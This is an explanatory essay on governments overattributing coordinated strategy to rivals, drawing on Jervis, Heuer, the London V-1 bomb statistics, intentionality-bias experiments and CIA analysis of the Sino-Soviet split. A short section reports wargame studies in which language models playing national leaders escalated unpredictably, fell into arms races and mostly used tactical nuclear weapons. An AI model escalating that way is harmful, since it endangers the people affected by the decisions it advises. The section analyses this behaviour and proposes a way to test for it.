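# Overattributing strategy to rivals and its effect on the AI race

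## What overattributing strategy means and why people do it

Overattributing strategy means explaining a rival's actions by a deliberate, coordinated plan when chance, competition, habit or internal disagreement explains them as well or better. If three Chinese companies release AI models in the same week, an analyst in Washington could conclude that officials in Beijing timed the releases for effect. But each company might have been meeting its own deadline in a crowded market, or one might have released its model first and the other two hurried so as not to look slow. The timing alone fits all three explanations. A government that believes there was a plan will want to respond, perhaps with export controls or funding for its own laboratories, whereas it would probably do nothing if it thought the timing was a coincidence.

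The opposite error, underattribution, is missing a real plan. Analysts usually lack the evidence to eliminate both errors. An analyst who demands strong proof of a plan will see fewer imaginary plans but miss more real ones. Early scholars of the subject thought that governments tend to see too much planning, and the tendency is not limited to one side. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how governments infer one another's intentions, reports that Chinese officials have described American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth." It is hard to tell whether those officials were wrong.

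### Jervis's hypotheses

Much of the theory goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he proposed fourteen patterns in how governments misjudge one another. Hypothesis 9 is that actors see the behavior of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is."

Jervis gave two reasons why people overattribute strategy. The first is that they fit too many events into a single pattern. Someone with a theory about a rival is slow to admit that an incident has nothing to do with the theory, and so treats it as another part of the pattern. The second is that outsiders see only the finished policy, not the bargaining between ministries, the misunderstandings, or the subordinates who ignored their instructions. So they construct a rational explanation, even though they know that kind of explanation would fail for their own government.

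In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's provocations were official policy, and each grew more suspicious.

Jervis noted similar beliefs outside diplomacy. In labor disputes, each side may wrongly believe that a distant headquarters controls the other. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united. Ignorance of the other side explains the House example a little less neatly, since members of the two parties work side by side, but it may matter more that they do not attend each other's private meetings.

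Jervis's Hypothesis 8 is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought leaders had more often wrongly feared a major hostile act than been lulled by a real aggressor. He suggested that some officials see suspicion as their job and others see it as playing safe. People who do not see themselves as threatening also find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

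Jervis's Hypothesis 11 is that leaders tend to credit their own influence when another state does something welcome, and to attribute unwelcome actions to that state's own motives. He took an example of the first tendency from the diplomat and historian George Kennan. American representatives protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions, and when the Soviets changed their position, the Americans thought they had brought it about. The second tendency matters more for overattribution. When a state tightens its policy because a rival has frightened it, the rival will often see the change as part of a plan the state had all along.

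Such a picture can survive a great deal of evidence, partly because people overlook that evidence consistent with their theory may also be consistent with other theories (Hypothesis 14). In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' early course fit that expectation. It fit an invasion equally well, and the Germans did invade. Jervis's rule was that evidence helps in choosing between theories only if one of them cannot account for it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. The ships would have followed the same course under either plan, so the ratio was one and the course should not have changed anyone's beliefs about which plan was more likely.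 In this case people overlooked the dangerous explanation, so the same habit can also produce underattribution.

Jervis supported these claims with historical examples rather than counts, and he was wary of calling every misjudgment a bias, since someone with good grounds for thinking a state aggressive is being logical in distrusting its next move. He pointed out that Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own theory much as Chamberlain did, and that we can learn little about Churchill's method from the fact that he was right. Twenty years later, in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) added that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open. He also thought that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful dealings, and so know little about how accurately governments read each other when nothing goes wrong. Both points make it hard to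 say how common overattribution is, even though examples are easy to find.

### Heuer and the analyst as storyteller

Richards Heuer brought the idea to the CIA. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on experiments in cognitive psychology. In the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, he explains that a scientist can compare many cases to see whether a supposed cause and its effect vary together. An analyst who asks why a foreign government did something usually has one case, in which many things changed at once. So the analyst works like a historian, choosing a few leading ideas and arranging the available facts into a story. More than one story will usually fit the facts, and the analyst settles on the one that seems most coherent.

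People look for coherence in events. When they find no pattern, they tend to suspect that they lack information, and seldom consider that the events may be random. They also prefer explanations that involve a central plan, which Heuer treated as a separate bias. Analysts know that policies come out of blunders, coincidences, badly executed orders and bargaining among half-independent agencies. But they have trouble fitting these into a story because the evidence usually comes years later, with memoirs and opened archives, while speeches and strategy documents are available on the day.

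Heuer traced several mistakes to the assumption of central direction. An analyst who assumes it will read too much into the remarks of one official who may have been speaking only for himself. The analyst will also overestimate how much the United States can influence the other government, and will see duplicity when a policy wavers because leaders are weak or ministries are quarreling.

Heuer judged that most of his fellow analysts were not especially prone to conspiracy theories, despite seeing more hard evidence of real plots than most people do, or perhaps because of it. He presumed, but did not measure, that the milder bias affects their work in many small ways. He also quoted Jervis in support of this, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings. Psychologists have since tested parts of the claim in the laboratory.

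### The London flying bombs

Heuer's best example of people finding purpose in chance is the German bombing of London. Residents came up with explanations for where the bombs fell, and some used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter.

The numbers come from R. D. Clarke, who worked for the Prudential Assurance Company. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at England. These were small pilotless aircraft carrying nearly a tonne of explosive, and Londoners often asserted that they landed in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, put the assertion to a test. He took 144 square kilometers of south London, divided the area into 576 squares of a quarter of a square kilometer each, and counted the hits in every square. There were 537 in all, an average (m) of 537/576, or about 0.93 per square. If each bomb was equally likely to land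 in any square, regardless of where the others had landed, the Poisson formula gives the number of squares that should have exactly k hits:

576 × e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Hits in a square | Squares counted | Squares expected by chance (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 229 | 226.7 |
| one | 211 | 211.4 |
| two | 93 | 98.5 |
| three | 35 | 30.6 |
| four | 7 | 7.1 |
| five or more | 1 | 1.6 |

Real clustering would have left more squares with no hits or several hits than chance predicts, and fewer in between. Clarke found no such pattern. He measured the mismatch with the chi-squared statistic, which takes the gap between the actual and expected count in each row, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total was 1.17, and purely random bombing would produce a mismatch at least that large 88 percent of the time.

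The groups of craters that residents saw were real. In Clarke's data, 43 squares took three or more hits each. Those squares made up about 7 percent of the area and received 26 percent of the bombs. One of them must have taken seven, while 229 squares took none. Anyone who lived in the square with seven would have wanted a reason. But chance alone would produce about 39 squares with three or more hits, so the groups needed no other explanation. The mathematician William Feller used Clarke's data in his probability textbook and concluded that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster."

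The same arithmetic applies to the three AI releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's firms release an average of one notable model a week, each independently of the others. Then about 8 percent of weeks, or roughly four a year, will contain three or more releases. This is the base rate, or how often the event happens anyway. Because at least one such week occurs by chance in nearly every year, noticing one after the fact is almost no evidence of coordination. It would be some evidence if an analyst had named the week in advance. Firms also respond to the same holidays, trade fairs and competitors, which makes crowded weeks more common even without any plan.

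The bombs did follow a plan at a larger scale. Germany launched 10,386 of them during the 291 days of the attack, mainly at London (Evans and Delaney, *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*). Their engines cut out at a range corresponding roughly to Tower Bridge (Shaw 2019, *A Sort of Inverse Square Law*). Clarke had also deliberately picked an area where the density of hits was nearly constant. *The flying bomb and the actuary* (Shaw and Shaw 2019) repeated his test with impacts from the old London County Council damage maps. A similar stretch of south London again matched the random pattern, but north London had a lower density of hits. So a Londoner would have been right to infer that the Germans meant to hit London, but wrong to infer that they were sparing one street to punish the next. Claims about an industry need the same care about scale, because firms can broadly follow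 a national policy while the launch date of any one product has nothing to do with it.

### The security dilemma and the spiral model

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whatever it intends. No higher authority enforces promises between states, and a neighbor that is friendly today may not be in ten years. Many weapons that are useful for defense are also useful for attack. So when one state arms, a second has reason to arm too, and the first may end up no safer than before. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A common comparison is with a group of hunters who will catch a stag if they all hold their places. Each prefers the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more nervous.

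The spiral model of conflict adds misreading. Each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other, so both escalate. When a state arms out of fear, its leaders know they mean no harm and assume everyone else knows it too, which is Jervis's Hypothesis 12. If the rival arms in reply, they cannot see that it is afraid, because they think they have done nothing frightening. They conclude that the rival wants to dominate them, and they arm further. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whom Jervis quotes, wrote that "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear." Overattribution speeds up the spiral, because leaders who mistake a rival's scattered and partly accidental moves for a single program will think they face something more threatening than a frightened state.

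Jervis nonetheless criticized the writers who had applied the spiral model to the Cold War, among them Charles Osgood and Amitai Etzioni. He argued that their analysis depended on assuming, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and behaved aggressively out of fear. In his view, they disagreed with supporters of deterrence about what the Soviets wanted, and hardly at all about how international politics works. Whether a given rivalry is a spiral depends on the rival's actual aims, which are themselves in dispute.

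### What each error costs

In 1973, American analysts missed a real plan by Egypt and Syria to attack Israel. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1973) for 4 October, they judged major hostilities unlikely in the immediate future. They noted a Syrian buildup near the Golan Heights and an Egyptian military exercise, and thought these might lead to localized fighting or incidents. Two days later, Egyptian and Syrian forces struck Israeli positions in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, in what Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, calls coordinated attacks. The Watch Committee (1973), an American warning panel, met that day and found "no hard evidence" of a major, coordinated offensive. The panel favored an explanation close to the spiral model, an "action-reaction situation" in which each side had responded to threats it perceived until fighting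 broke out.

American agencies reviewed the failure in December. The reviewers conceded that the evidence of a coming Arab attack had not been conclusive, but they called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions analysts had drawn from it "starkly" wrong (Penney, 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*).

Jervis held that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to wars. The appeasers of the 1930s, he wrote, completely misread Hitler. The two errors can do very different amounts of harm, so it may be reasonable to lean toward one of them on purpose. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he compared the expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) of an unnecessary arms race with that of wrongly trusting a hostile state. Leaders who think the second is larger would not necessarily serve their own values by correcting their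 excessive suspicion.

This argument can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless arms race does 10 units of harm and a betrayal does 200. Suspicion then leads to less expected harm whenever the chance that the rival is hostile exceeds 10/210, or about 5 percent. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival is harmless could still sensibly prepare for the worst.

The argument is about what to do, though, and gives no reason to believe that the rival has a plan. An official who prepares for a 10 percent danger and then describes it as a certainty has gone beyond what the calculation supports. The calculation also treats the rival's hostility as fixed. Under the spiral model, hostility can grow, because preparing against a harmless state gives it a reason to arm. A government that counts only the price of its own weapons will therefore underestimate the harm of wrongly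 suspecting a rival.

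## What experiments show about seeing intention

Jervis drew mainly on history, where the actual amount of planning is often impossible to know. Heuer drew more on laboratory psychology, which can study a simpler version of the question. Psychologists describe or film an action that could be either deliberate or accidental and ask volunteers which it was. They call a general tendency to answer "deliberate" an intentionality bias. If it exists, it could be one source of overattribution.

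### Rosset's ambiguous sentences

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people assume every action is deliberate until further thought changes their minds. In the first of three studies, volunteers read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and chose between "on purpose" and "by accident." One group had 2.4 seconds per sentence and the other had 5. Rosset reasoned that recognizing an accident takes extra thought, so people in a hurry should see more intention.

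*Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019), a doctoral thesis, re-examines this work. Some sentences described things that usually happen by accident, such as "She broke the vase." The hurried group called 22 percent of these deliberate, and the other group 15 percent. The difference was in the direction Rosset predicted, but it was small, and even with 2.4 seconds to answer, people judged nearly four in five of these actions accidental. For ambiguous actions that are usually deliberate, the figures were 66 percent for the hurried group and 69 percent for the other.

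In the second study, volunteers read each sentence and described whatever came to mind, without being reminded that the action might have been an accident. They mostly imagined deliberate acts, even for the broken vase. This setup is closer to an analyst's situation, because reports about foreign governments rarely mention that an action might have been an accident.

The third study used memory as an indirect measure of effort. Some volunteers judged whether twelve sentences described deliberate or accidental acts, while others judged whether the sentences were pleasant or unpleasant. All were then unexpectedly asked to recall the sentences. Those who had judged intention remembered more of the accidental sentences. Rosset proposed that they had worked harder on those sentences because they first had to reject the idea that the act was deliberate. Another possible explanation is that accidents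 stand out more to someone looking for intention.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, repeated the test with a time limit. Unlike Rosset, they found that hurried volunteers were no more likely to call ambiguous actions deliberate. People also responded faster and more consistently to accidental actions than to deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing an accident takes extra thought. Eisenkoeck disputes part of this. The sample was smaller than Rosset's, and according to the thesis a difference did appear when the two kinds of ambiguous sentence were pooled.

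Eisenkoeck then ran a larger version online, with 294 people in the final sample. The table shows the percentage of sentences each group called deliberate. The last column is an added calculation, explained below.

| Type of sentence | Example | 5 seconds | 2.4 seconds | If one hurried answer in seven were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental | He sneezed from allergies | 5 | 12 | 12 |
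| Usually accidental | She broke the vase | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Usually deliberate | He ripped the piece of paper | 73 | 68 | 70 |
| Clearly deliberate | She baked a cake | 96 | 91 | 89 |

The second row repeats Rosset's main finding, and the difference is statistically significant. But time pressure moved the results in every row toward 50 percent, making people see more intention in accidents and less in deliberate acts. Careless guessing would have the same effect. If one in seven hurried answers were a coin toss and the rest matched the slower group's answers, the results would be within about two percentage points of Eisenkoeck's.

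Guessing probably does not explain everything, though. Eisenkoeck also analyzed the 207 people who made at most one mistake on the clear-cut sentences. Among them, the hurried volunteers still called more of the usually accidental acts deliberate than the unhurried ones did (28 percent against 23), while judgments of the usually deliberate acts barely differed. That looks like a real lean toward intention, but it is uncertain. Eisenkoeck had to drop everyone who missed a quarter or more of the sentences, and most of them were in the hurried group. The hurried volunteers who remained may have been people who tend to jump to conclusions anyway.

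The wording of the sentences is another problem. Rosset acknowledged that English often marks accidents with extra words such as "by mistake," so a plain sentence may suggest a deliberate act. In other experiments, volunteers in a hurry were more likely to see intention in the subject of a sentence and less likely to see it in the object. A headline like "China releases three AI models" makes a country the subject, and could suggest a single actor with a purpose before readers consider which companies were involved. This extrapolates from sentences about individual people, and effects of wording can be fragile. An earlier experiment found that people see more intention in "was doing" than in "did," but the effect vanished when twelve groups of researchers repeated it.

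### A finger on a keyboard

In a 2014 experiment described by Eisenkoeck, the psychologists Moore and Pope used video instead of language. Volunteers watched 24 short clips of a hand resting on a keyboard, with one finger strapped to a key. The researchers told them that in some clips the person would press the key and in others a hidden pulley would pull the finger down. Every clip actually showed the same movement, caused by the pulley, but volunteers judged 64 percent of the movements deliberate.

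Moore and Pope took any rate of "deliberate" answers above 50 percent as a sign of bias. But the volunteers had not been told that half the clips showed deliberate movements, and in ordinary life nearly every key press is deliberate. Someone who expects the same in the laboratory will answer "deliberate" more often than not when a clip is ambiguous.

Eisenkoeck used the same clips to test Rosset's explanation. If people need spare mental capacity to see an accident, then holding digits in memory should make them see more intention. In the laboratory, 42 volunteers judged about 62 percent of the movements deliberate, and the digits made no difference. Online, 323 people judged 59 percent deliberate with no digits, 61 percent with one and 63 percent with six, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A separate study of 312 people aged 12 to 67 found no change with age, although Rosset's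 theory implies that people should get better at recognizing accidents as they mature. Researchers working with Rosset found that drunk volunteers saw more intention than sober ones, but alcohol affects so many abilities that it is hard to say why.

In several experiments, people tended to see actions as intentional, but there is little evidence that everyone assumes intention automatically and then corrects for it.

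### Conspiracy beliefs

People who are more inclined to see intention might also be readier to believe in plots. Brotherton and French (2015) tested this with students in *Intention Seekers*. They asked each student to describe the image that came to mind for twelve of Rosset's most ambiguous sentences, including "She kicked the dog." The students then said whether each act they had imagined was deliberate. Afterwards they rated statements such as the claim that someone is suppressing new technology because it would harm existing industry.

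The 86 students whose answers the researchers kept had imagined an average of about 7.5 of the 12 acts as deliberate. Those who saw more intention agreed slightly more with the conspiracy statements. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in one measure account for about 5 percent of the differences in the other. A second study, also with 86 people, found a link of similar size.

A tendency to attribute human feelings to animals and objects predicted conspiracy belief much better. It had no detectable relation to seeing intention in the sentences, so the two seem to be separate habits. Brotherton and French also point out that conspiracy belief could lead people to see intention, rather than the reverse. Someone who already thinks that hidden groups run the world may expect intention everywhere, including in a sentence about a dog. This second possibility is at least as important for governments,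 since an official who has spent years studying a rival's plots interprets every new report in light of that experience.

### The attribution error

In 1967 the psychologists Jones and Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Even readers who knew that the writer had not chosen which side to defend tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay favored Castro. People tend to explain behavior by a person's character and give too little weight to circumstances, which psychologists call correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error. Morewedge, in *Correspondence Bias*, describes the same habit in judgments about ability, emotion and morality, and offers a scale that measures how prone a person is to it.

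This result is better supported than the intentionality bias. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, reports that a large multi-laboratory project successfully repeated a study of this kind in 2018. The cause of the effect is less settled, and Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) mention dozens of competing theories.

A reader can reasonably infer something about a writer's views even from an assigned essay. Suppose that half of all writers support Castro, that every supporter will write a pro-Castro essay when told to, and that one opponent in five will refuse. A pro-Castro essay is then 1.25 times as likely to come from a given supporter as from a given opponent, so the reader should raise the chance that the writer is a supporter from 50 to about 56 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would be an error. Similarly, when a Chinese company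 praises a government plan that it could hardly criticize in public, the praise is weak evidence that the company is following the plan.

The attribution error is also different from seeing a plan where there was none. An observer who attributes a missile test to a government's character might think the government is aggressive, or that it is careless and badly run, but only the first view is likely to lead to talk of strategy.

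Heuer also relied on Jones and Nisbett's 1971 claim that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) names their work among the starting points for research on biased judgment. If the claim were generally true, each government would see its own arms purchases as forced on it and its rival's as a sign of ambition.

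Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no such difference, and the average effect was zero after he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A handful of supportive studies had been cited for decades, while textbooks had left out many with null or opposite results.

When bad and good events are separated, the difference appears for bad events and reverses for good ones. People tend to attribute someone else's bad behavior to character and that person's good behavior to circumstances. This closely resembles Jervis's Hypothesis 11, in which leaders attribute unwelcome actions to the other state's own motives and take credit for welcome ones. Analysts spend most of their time on a rival's unwelcome actions, so Malle's result weakens Heuer's general rule more than its application to rivals. However, the studies were about individuals, and an agency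 explaining a foreign ministry's actions may behave differently.

### Do these biases favor hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that the biases they listed all push leaders toward confrontation. People exaggerate their opponents' hostility because they overlook the pressures those opponents face. They are too optimistic about their chances in a war. They will gamble to avoid a certain loss, which can keep a losing war going. They also value a concession less because the opponent offered it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews liked an actual Israeli peace proposal less when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

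Kahneman and Renshon advised leaders to recognize that hawkish arguments start with an unfair advantage, without claiming that hawks are always wrong. But a list of biases cannot establish which way governments err overall, because the answer depends on which biases are included. Leaders may also dismiss warnings because an attack would be frightening or expensive to prepare for, and the habit of fitting new reports into an old theory preserves a comfortable theory as well as an alarming one.

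The spiral model blames escalation partly on leaders who cannot imagine that anyone fears them. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested whether it helps to ask people to see a dispute as the other side does, using parallel survey experiments with the American and Chinese publics. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries. Taking the other side's perspective was a weaker remedy than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals.

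Thinking about a rival's viewpoint helps if the rival seems frightened. But people have only their own picture of the rival to work with, as when an American tries to think like Beijing. If they already believe that the rival wants to dominate, imagining its viewpoint may just make that ambition more vivid.

### Are analysts any different?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Intelligence analysts choose their work, train for it and have more than 2.4 seconds to make a judgment. Heuer asked experienced analysts on his training courses whether the laboratory findings applied to them, and reports broad agreement. He also replicated several of the experiments with analysts in class, but these were small, informal demonstrations and he did not publish the results.

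Research on expertise gives little reason to expect that experts avoid overattributing intention. In *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter for a National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, Spellman (2011) concludes that most reasoning errors occur in experts as well as novices and are hard to remove. Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that intelligence agents were more swayed than students by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses, and were also more confident. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public and found that scholars had overstated the differences between the two groups. These studies covered many kinds of judgment, few of which concern whether an act was planned.

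Experience helps in some jobs. According to Spellman, an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is predictable and the expert has had many chances to learn from feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone judging whether a foreign government coordinated a set of announcements may wait thirty years for the archives to open, or never find out.

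Analysts also have a source of error that volunteers lack. Historians write more about successful deceptions than about operations in which the enemy did not try to deceive anyone. Heuer thought that this could make deception seem more common than it is, and so make analysts too ready to see it. But expectations can also hide deception, and Heuer thought that a deception which supports the target's existing beliefs seldom fails. During the Second World War the British tried to discredit a German agent whom they secretly controlled, hoping to make their other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing that he was loyal, however blatant his behavior became.

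Hindsight then distorts how people judge both errors. In one set of experiments that Spellman describes, people read about the run-up to an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. Even when asked to ignore the result, each group thought the outcome it had read about had been the likely one. People who review an intelligence failure also know the outcome, so the warning signs will look clearer to them than they did to the analysts on duty.

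### What correction achieves

Heuer's remedy is called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then makes a table showing how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then tries to rule explanations out and favors the one with the least evidence against it. An analyst using this method would give almost no weight to the timing of the three AI releases, because it fits every explanation. An internal message in which one firm's staff complain that a competitor's launch is rushing them would be much more useful.

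Analysis of competing hypotheses guards against the mistake over the German ships in 1940, but it has done poorly in trials. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested 50 analysts, half of whom had recently learned the method. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct answer. Those using the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who worked however they liked.

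Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found mixed evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also found signs that it can make judgments less consistent and that trained analysts do not always follow all the steps. In an earlier, smaller trial, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

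Mandel's team got better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged the estimates of several analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 percent. But averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from person to person, so it cannot help if all the analysts share the same wrong picture of a rival.

Training can also reduce the attribution error, at least on questionnaires. In a 2015 study, *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge's team had volunteers play one session of a computer game about biases that matter in intelligence work, including this one. Biased answers fell by about a third immediately and were still about a quarter below the starting level two months later. It is unknown whether the effect would hold under the pressure of a real crisis.

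None of these trials asked analysts to decide whether a foreign government had acted on a plan. The tribes task tests whether people can combine probabilities, not whether they would think to include "nobody planned this" among the hypotheses they evaluate in the table.

### Language models as analysts

Governments may increasingly use language models to interpret a rival's behavior, and the models could make the same mistake. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, all now several generations old, in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated at times, often unpredictably, and they tended to fall into arms races. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three more recent models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games.

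A high rate of escalation does not prove that a model overreads intent. It might read its opponent correctly and favor force, or treat the exercise as a game it should win. Payne's simulation included accidents, in which a move came out more violent than the model had chosen. A direct test of overattribution would compare how the opposing model explained these accidents with how it explained deliberate moves. The test would also need cases in which the opponent really was hiding a plan, because otherwise a model that called everything an accident would score well.

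### From the laboratory to governments

There is fairly good evidence that people tend to see ambiguous acts as intentional, though the tendency is small and its cause is disputed. There is better evidence that people attribute behavior too much to character when circumstances constrain it. Both findings come from judgments about one person doing one thing. Seeing one plan behind the separate acts of a ministry, three companies and a newspaper is a more complicated mistake, which these experiments did not test. The ambiguous sentences they used each have a single subject, so volunteers had no chance to see coordination that wasn't there.

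It is also an assumption that an individual analyst's bias survives inside an agency. Analysts review each other's drafts, and some will have different theories. Review might cancel out a bias of a few points, or it might strengthen the bias if everyone studied the same famous deceptions and the agency punishes missed attacks more than false alarms. That unequal punishment could lead an agency to overattribute strategy even if none of its analysts were biased.

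Heuer wrote in 1981 that it is hard to show that a cognitive tendency was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgment. Records can sometimes show that officials believed in a plan that did not exist, but they seldom show whether the belief came from a cognitive tendency, bad information, or a reasonable decision to prepare for the worst.

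## The communist bloc as a single actor

For much of the 1950s, American leaders treated the Soviet Union and China as one actor with one plan. The two governments were quarreling for most of that time, and by 1969 their soldiers were shooting at each other. This is a good case for testing the centralization hypothesis because the US government has since declassified many of its analysts' papers, including those of analysts who disagreed.

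In December 1948, as Mao Zedong's armies were winning the Chinese civil war, American intelligence analysts called the Chinese Communist Party "an instrument of Soviet policy" and saw no chance of a split for the time being. Suettinger, in *Selected China NIEs, 1948-1976*, an introduction to the declassified estimates, argues that equating the two countries' policies was fully justified in the period that followed. Mao and Stalin signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Later that year Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and Soviet pilots flew on the same side.

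The Sino-Soviet alliance was real, but Stalin and Mao were on bad terms from the start. Stalin had given Mao's enemies, the Nationalists, far more military aid than he gave Mao. The treaty negotiations were long and bitter, and Mao complained years later that Stalin had avoided meeting him. Some of this reached Washington. Ford reports in *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split* that Secretary of State Dean Acheson noted privately in February 1950 that Mao was said to be "highly dissatisfied" with Soviet demands.

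Song (2018), in *American Perceptions of Sino-Soviet Relations*, argues that American views were fairly open before 1950 and then hardened for four reasons: the communist victory in China, the anticommunist campaigns of the McCarthy era, China's entry into the Korean War, and NSC-68, a policy paper that described Soviet ambitions as worldwide. Of these, only the Korean intervention revealed much about how closely the two governments cooperated. Mao had won the civil war largely without Soviet help, and the McCarthy campaigns and NSC-68 were American developments. Several of the State Department's China experts also lost their jobs after members of Congress accused their bureau of communist sympathies, which left fewer people who might have objected.

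### The analysts who read the propaganda

Within the CIA, doubts that the communist bloc was a single actor began among people who monitored foreign broadcasts and translated foreign documents. In April 1952 they published a short study in which they found that Soviet and Chinese propaganda differed about Soviet aid to China's war effort in Korea and about China's standing in the communist world.

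In 1953 three of these analysts, Philip Bridgham, Arthur Cohen and Leonard Jaffe, studied how each side wrote about Mao as a theorist. Chinese writers had claimed in 1951 that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist-Leninist theory, and that colonized countries could follow his example. Soviet writers responded coolly. The dispute mattered politically because communist parties based their authority on having the correct theory. If Mao's theory was the right one for Asia, Asian revolutionaries might look to Beijing instead of Moscow for leadership. The analysts predicted that worsening relations would probably show up first in disagreements about theory, and they largely did.

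The Chinese and Soviet parties' statements took patience to interpret because each party attacked the other by criticizing someone else. In April 1960 a Chinese journal published "Long Live Leninism," a fierce article that attacked only the Yugoslav leader Tito by name. Many observers therefore doubted that relations with the Soviet Union had reached a new low. The senior Chinese official Bo Yibo later confirmed in his memoirs that the Soviet Union was the target.

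In 1956 Ray Cline, who ran the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence, set up a small Sino-Soviet Studies Group. From 1959 it produced the Esau papers, named after the man in the Bible who lost his birthright to his younger brother. According to the CIA's *The Caesar, Polo, and Esau Papers*, other offices did not have to approve these working papers, so the analysts could disagree with the official line.

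The first papers concerned the people's communes, the enormous rural collectives that Mao introduced in 1958. In one, the analysts examined how much Soviet leaders had known about the plan in advance, which seemed to be less than one would expect if the two parties were working closely together. A single leadership directing both countries would hardly have let one of them launch such a program without knowing about it. This was better evidence than the two governments' declarations of friendship, which both would have kept publishing whether or not they were getting along.

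Cline recalled "furious opposition" to the group's work. According to Bridgham, a senior person in a competing office tried to have it disbanded, and one analyst who refused to recant received a bad performance report. Ford, one of the dissenting analysts, describes a 1960 meeting at which senior experts on communism told the dissenters they had "19th-century minds" for thinking the quarrel was about national interests. The experts said that communist theory regarded such conflicts as merely "nonantagonistic contradictions."

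The dissenters generally knew Chinese history, including the territory that Russia had taken from China and the disastrous uprisings that Moscow had urged on the Chinese communists in the 1920s. Their opponents tended to be experts on Soviet affairs and communist theory, or senior officials too busy to study the propaganda. Each group's training shaped what it noticed. The dissenters turned out to be right, but Ford concedes that there was little hard evidence before about 1960, so it was not unreasonable for an official to want more than differences in newspaper articles before changing American policy.

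### The official estimates

National Intelligence Estimates, the formal judgments agreed among the US intelligence agencies, changed more slowly than the views of individual CIA analysts. The table summarizes the main estimates, using the passages that Ford quotes.

| Date | What the agencies judged |
|---|---|
| January 1956 | Shared aims and China's dependence on Moscow will prevent any significant weakening of ties through at least 1960 |
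| March 1957 | Conflicts of interest will "probably" arise, but it is "highly unlikely" that either side will let them impair solidarity |
| July 1959 | Reconciling the two sides' interests will probably become "increasingly difficult," but neither has a "feasible alternative" to the alliance |
| August 1960 | Discord has increased sharply, but the forces holding the two together will remain the stronger for at least five years |
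| December 1960 | The differences are so basic that a genuine resolution is "unlikely" |
| February 1962 | Relations are just short of a definitive split, and the chance of avoiding one in 1962 is "no better than even" |
| May 1963 | The two sides have "incompatible national and party interests" |

Through August 1960, the agencies acknowledged more and more disagreement between China and the Soviet Union but still concluded that the alliance would hold. This was partly because of the drafting process. Ford wrote the first draft of the August 1960 estimate, but some senior members of his own office, the CIA's Office of National Estimates, insisted on weakening its judgments while the agencies were agreeing on the text.

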